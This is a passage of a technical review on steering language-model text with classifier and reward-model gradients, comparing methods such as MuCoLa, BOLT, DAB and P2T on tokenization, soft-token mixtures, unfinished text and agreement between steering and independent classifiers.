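This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what step 4 can reveal. The score is the log-probability of "positive", and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.05 for the current text, "The film was dull".

| Replacement for "dull" | Forecast change | New probability | Actual change |
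|---|---|---|---|
| awards | +4.2 | 0.08 | +0.47 |
| wonderful | +3.1 | 0.98 | +2.98 |
| moving | +2.0 | 0.80 | +2.77 |
| fine | +1.2 | 0.60 | +2.48 |
| long | −0.5 | 0.04 | −0.22 |

The rank correlation here is 0.40, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. A program that always takes the top-ranked token would write "The film was awards", while one that tries the top three and keeps the best would write "The film was wonderful". The gradient can therefore be accurate enough to propose candidates but not to choose among them.

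### A shared vocabulary

The scorer's gradient for token 500 is useful only if token 500 stands for the same string in the language model and the scorer. If the two vocabularies contain the same strings in a different order, a lookup table fixes the mismatch. But the scorer has no gradient for language model tokens missing from its own vocabulary, as Tejaswi and colleagues found with LLaDA.

The hardest case is when the language model and the scorer split words differently. Suppose both treat "dull" as one token, but "wonderful" is one token for the language model and two for the scorer, "wonder" and "ful". A soft token that mixes "dull" and "wonderful" would then have to take up both one position and two in the scorer's input, which would put every later word at two positions at once. No average of embeddings can represent this. Best-of-N and reweighting avoid the problem because they can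 give the scorer ordinary text, which it splits with its own tokenizer.

Kumar and colleagues solved this problem for MuCoLa by replacing the embedding table of RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, with GPT-2's. A new matrix, learned during training, shrinks GPT-2's embeddings to the size RoBERTa uses. They then trained the toxicity classifier on 320,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and it reached about 93% accuracy on comments not used in training. The sentiment classifiers reached about 92% on film reviews and 98% on Yelp reviews. The classifiers were therefore accurate on human text after the swap, but retraining a reward model with billions of parameters in this way would take far more compute.

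Two valid ways of splitting a text into tokens can lead to updates that affect other texts differently. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) shows this with a small policy-gradient example, which doesn't involve a classifier's gradient. Four words, "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", are equally likely, and the program rewards "ab". If each word is one token, the other three lose probability equally. If each letter is a token, "aa" keeps its probability, because it gains from its first letter what it loses from its second, and only "ba" and "bb" become less likely.

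### Scorers that read mixtures

Soft tokens are useful only if the scorer responds to a mixture of tokens roughly as it would to a blend of their meanings. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models process soft tokens. They studied "soft thinking", in which a model reasons by feeding back an average of token embeddings, weighted by its next-token probabilities, instead of choosing a token.

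They recorded almost a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. At each step they ran the model once with the mixture, once with only its most probable token, and once with only its second most probable token. The predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the top token, and often about as different as possible from those from the second token.

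Many of these mixtures presumably had one dominant token, which would explain part of the result. So Wu and colleagues also mixed 60% of one token with 40% of another that had a different meaning, and looked at which next words the model's intermediate layers favoured. In the first two or three layers, words that fit either token became more likely. After that, the layers favoured almost only words that fit the 60% token.

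Soft thinking was also less accurate than ordinary sampling. Across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, average accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.1% for one model, from 82.4% to 80.1% for a second, and from 83.0% to 79.2% for a third. Adding Gumbel noise to the mixtures improved the results.

If a classifier behaves the same way, its gradient at a mixture will be badly misleading. Suppose its score for a mixture of "dull" and "wonderful" stays at 0.05 until "wonderful" makes up 40%, then rises linearly to 0.98 at 60% and stays there. At 37% "wonderful", the gradient is zero, although switching entirely to "wonderful" would raise the score by 0.93. At 50%, extrapolating the slope to 100% gives a rise of 2.3, which is impossible for a probability.

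This is an extrapolation, since Wu and colleagues studied next-token predictions and measured no gradients. Han and colleagues' SSD-LM is evidence that it doesn't always hold. SSD-LM fed soft tokens to an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, and a separate classifier assigned the intended sentiment to 94% of the outputs.

Different mixtures can also produce the same embedding, and no classifier can then tell them apart. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SofT-GRPO* that this happens because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, which makes the token embeddings linearly dependent. In the one-dimensional example, "good" is +2, "fine" is 0 and "bad" is −2, so half "good" and half "bad" gives exactly the embedding of "fine". The classifier cannot distinguish a lukewarm review from one that is undecided between praise and contempt. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens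 and 1,280 dimensions, there are at least 48,976 independent ways to change a mixture's proportions without changing its embedding.

Zheng and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax to keep mixtures close to real tokens, but this works only at low temperatures. Their experiments suggest that a network can learn to use mixtures through training, which a frozen scorer has not had. After reinforcement learning with soft thinking, models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did slightly better than after ordinary GRPO, by 0.13 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 2.19 points with 32 attempts.

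### Scorers that read unfinished text

PPLM and GGRO rate a text before it is complete, while MuCoLa, BOLT and SEA rate complete drafts. Rating an unfinished text is a different task from the one most reward models learn. The usual training loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

The reward model's training loss includes only complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can therefore minimize this loss perfectly and still assign any values to unfinished responses. In their extreme case, the reward is zero until the last token, so guidance by such a model could change only that token.

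The proof shows what can happen but not how often it does. A network trained on complete responses may still generalize sensibly to their beginnings. To find out how much is lost by training only on complete responses, Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on beginnings too. They cut both responses in each pair at the same length and labelled the beginning of the preferred response as better. With unlimited data, the resulting reward reflects how likely a beginning is to lead to a preferred response.

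They used it to reweight likely tokens, as ARGS does with a reward model trained on complete responses. A separate reward model rated 100 finished texts per task. UltraFeedback is a collection of varied instructions.

| Method | Forum summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Trained on beginnings, most probable token | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
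| Trained on beginnings, random sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

ARGS always picks the token with the highest total, so the third row is the fairest comparison. Training the reward model on partial responses clearly helped with summaries and made no difference in dialogue. On UltraFeedback, the gain of 0.20 is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.12. ARGS beat unsteered sampling on all three tasks, so ordinary reward models provide some information about unfinished text. But best-of-10, which only rates complete responses, was far ahead on two of the three tasks.

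The labels reflect how the responses in the training data ended, but the language model being steered may continue the same beginning differently. Rashid and colleagues used only reward values, so their results don't show whether training on beginnings also improves the gradient.

### How far a linear estimate reaches

The gradient describes a tiny change, while replacing a token is a large one. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, give both the exact effect and its linear estimate. Their method, P2T, asks how much the reward R would fall if a "null" token with little meaning replaced token i:

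exact: I_i = R(text) − R(text with token i replaced)

estimate: I_i ≈ g_i·(e_i − e_null)

Here e_i is the token's embedding and g_i is the reward's gradient with respect to it. The exact version needs an extra run of the reward model for each token, while the estimate needs one forward and one backward pass for the whole text.

The three-token example shows how the two can differ. Let the reward be log σ(e) and let "fine", at 0, be the null token.

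| Token | Exact effect | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| good | +0.57 | +0.24 |
| bad | −1.43 | −1.76 |

Both estimates have the right sign, but the one for "good" is less than half the true value. The classifier is nearly saturated there, so the slope at "good" is a poor guide to how much the score would drop without the word.

P2T uses the estimates to set each token's reward within a reasoning step. The step's reward, R_s, comes from a process reward model, which is trained to score solutions step by step and so can score unfinished ones. Each token receives R_s plus a bonus of 0.5 × w_i × R_s, where w_i is the token's share of the step's total influence, ignoring signs. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% after ordinary GRPO, 50.6% when every token also received the step's reward, and 53.8% with P2T's bonuses.

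Wu and colleagues don't compare the estimates with exact substitution, so the evidence for their accuracy is indirect. The choice of null token mattered a great deal:

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings | 52.5% |
| All zeros | 51.4% |
| End-of-response token | 50.3% |

With the end-of-response token, P2T did no better than giving every token the same reward. Wu and colleagues explain that this token marks the answer as complete, which affects the reward model's score. They suggest that the zero vector and the average did worse than the padding token because the reward model is never trained on such inputs, which may make the linear estimate less reliable.

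Rewarding some tokens and penalizing others based on the estimates' signs lowered accuracy to 52.6%. The paper's explanation is that the positive and negative amounts don't balance within a step, but unreliable signs would have the same effect.

The bonuses are also surprisingly small for such a large gain. If influence is spread evenly over a step of 100 tokens, each token's reward rises by only 0.5%. In the DATC experiments, which used a different task and model, P2T did no better than plain GRPO.

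A more direct measurement comes from *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026). It shrinks a token's hidden state at one layer, in eight worked solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and compares the drop in the final answer's log-probability with the linear forecast. The median drop was within about 10% of the forecast, but individual forecasts could still be far too high or too low, and the comparison covers only the quarter of cases with the largest effects. Shrinking a hidden state also differs from replacing the token with another one.

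The clearest evidence on actual word substitutions still comes from Du and colleagues, who found that a sampler using linear forecasts across GPT-2's whole vocabulary had almost all its proposals rejected.

DAB's formula for choosing bias tokens adds a further error because, like GGRO's, it leaves out the current token's gradient. This distorts the odds of keeping that token. If the current token has a gradient of 5 and two alternatives have 3 and 1, sampling from the correct forecasts at a temperature of 1 would keep the current token 87% of the time, while DAB's formula would keep it 4% of the time. Some of the many token changes that Pynadath and Zhang count as an advantage of DAB may therefore replace words that were already the best choice. DAB can tolerate this because it returns the best of its 20 drafts.

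### Features that people care about

Even when a gradient predicts the score perfectly, following it can make the text worse if the score depends on patterns that people ignore. The same problem is familiar from images, where following an ordinary classifier's gradient from a picture of a dog towards "cat" changes the pixels almost invisibly, but enough for the classifier to label the picture a cat when a person still sees a dog.

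Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that a different kind of training can largely fix this. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image x by a small amount δ, chosen to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible, and the classifier learns from the altered image:

minimize the average of max loss(x + δ, label), with δ no larger than ε

Under this rule, the classifier can't use patterns that a tiny change can reverse, so it has to rely on larger features such as shapes. Santurkar and colleagues then followed the gradient of a single classifier trained this way and obtained recognizable pictures of the requested class. They used the same procedure to fill in missing parts of images and to turn one kind of object into another.

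It is unclear whether this works for text. A small change to a word's embedding usually doesn't turn it into another word's embedding, so a classifier can be robust to such changes and still misclassify text when a word is substituted. MuCoLa, BOLT and DAB all used classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

The closest test in text comes from Kumar and colleagues, who kept MuCoLa's sampler and changed the kind of classifier. They reasoned that a generative classifier like GeDi's might be more robust because it must account for every word. The table shows the share of texts that a third-party classifier, trained on 15 sentiment datasets, rated as positive. All the steering classifiers were trained on film reviews except the last, which is GPT-2 itself with the desired sentiment described in words.

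| Steering classifier | 12 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | Perplexity at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 88.0% | 91.3% | 27.9 |
| Generative, as in GeDi | 97.0% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 45.6 |
| Generative, as in DExperts | 94.0% | 93.7% | 84.7% | 32.2 |
| GPT-2 with a description | 94.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% | 53.0 |

The generative classifiers gave better control at 20 tokens, but their texts had higher perplexity. The advantage in control disappeared at 50 tokens. These results don't establish that a generative classifier has a more meaningful gradient.

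Kumar and colleagues' results show that a classifier's accuracy on human text is a poor guide to how well it steers. The Yelp classifier, trained on about 280,000 reviews per class, was 98% accurate on Yelp's test set, while the film-review classifier, trained on about 4,000 per class, was 92% accurate on its own. Yet when each was used to steer 20-token texts, 83.0% were positive with the Yelp classifier and 88.0% with the film-review classifier, which Kumar and colleagues call surprising.

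### Steering classifiers and independent ones

If steering exploits quirks of one classifier, that classifier's score should rise more than other classifiers' scores on the same texts. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for BOLT and three earlier methods, using the share of texts with the intended sentiment.

| Method | Steering classifier | Separate classifier | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 61.5% | 55.1% | not tested |
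| MuCoLa | 93.2% | 86.6% | 65.0% |
| Mix-and-Match | 96.1% | 85.0% | 33.9% |
| BOLT | 95.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% |

The separate classifier's ratings were 6 to 16 points lower in every case. Mix-and-Match dropped 11 points, more than MuCoLa, even though it does not use the energy's gradient. Selecting texts by their score can also exploit a classifier's errors, as happens in best-of-N.

Scores drop much more from the separate classifier to people (51 points for Mix-and-Match) than from one classifier to the other. The two classifiers evidently share errors that people don't make, so their agreement is weak evidence of real improvement. Mix-and-Match's texts also had by far the highest perplexity, and people may not have recognized any sentiment in garbled text. Without human ratings of unsteered text, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 57% to 65% is due to steering.

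Pynadath and Zhang used two separate classifiers. One was trained on the same Yelp reviews as the steering classifier but kept RoBERTa's original embeddings, and the other was trained on film reviews. The numbers are average probabilities of positive sentiment. LM-Steer learns a fixed change to the language model's embeddings from labelled text and uses no classifier during generation.

| Method | Steering classifier | Separate, same reviews | Separate, film reviews |
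|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| MuCoLa | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| BOLT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| DAB | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| LM-Steer | none | 0.90 | 0.95 |

COLD, BOLT and DAB scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on the first separate classifier than on the steering classifier. Both classifiers had the same training data, so differences in the data can't explain the drop. Part of the gain was specific to the steering classifier. MuCoLa's score didn't drop, possibly because the method stops optimizing the score once the text passes a threshold.

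The film-review classifier gave every method a higher rating than the other separate classifier did, but it may rate most text as more positive. Checking this would require its ratings of unsteered text, which the table doesn't include. Kumar and colleagues do report such ratings. Two of their three outside classifiers rated about 47% of plain GPT-2's 20-token texts as positive, and the third rated 61% as positive.

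Their results also separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the gradient. The table shows the share of 20-token texts rated positive by classifiers trained on film reviews or on Yelp.

| Method | Steered with | Film-review judge | Yelp judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | nothing | 46.7% | 47.7% |
| MuCoLa | film reviews | 84.6% | 77.5% |
| MuCoLa | Yelp | 83.0% | 83.6% |
| DExperts | film reviews | 91.2% | 83.4% |
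| DExperts | Yelp | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| GeDi | film reviews | 99.0% | 96.3% |
| GeDi | Yelp | 84.0% | 95.7% |

Every method scored higher with the judge trained on the same kind of data as its scorer. DExperts and GeDi use no gradient, yet the difference is at least as large for them as for MuCoLa with the same data, except when GeDi is steered with film reviews. Much of the gap between steering classifiers and independent ones therefore comes from what each classifier learned to label positive.

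An independent classifier can also overrate text that nobody optimized against it. LM-Steer had the highest rating from the separate Yelp classifier, at 0.90, with a perplexity of 72. One of its texts begins "The horseman delivers a stunningly beautiful, wonderfully lyrical, beautifully tender".
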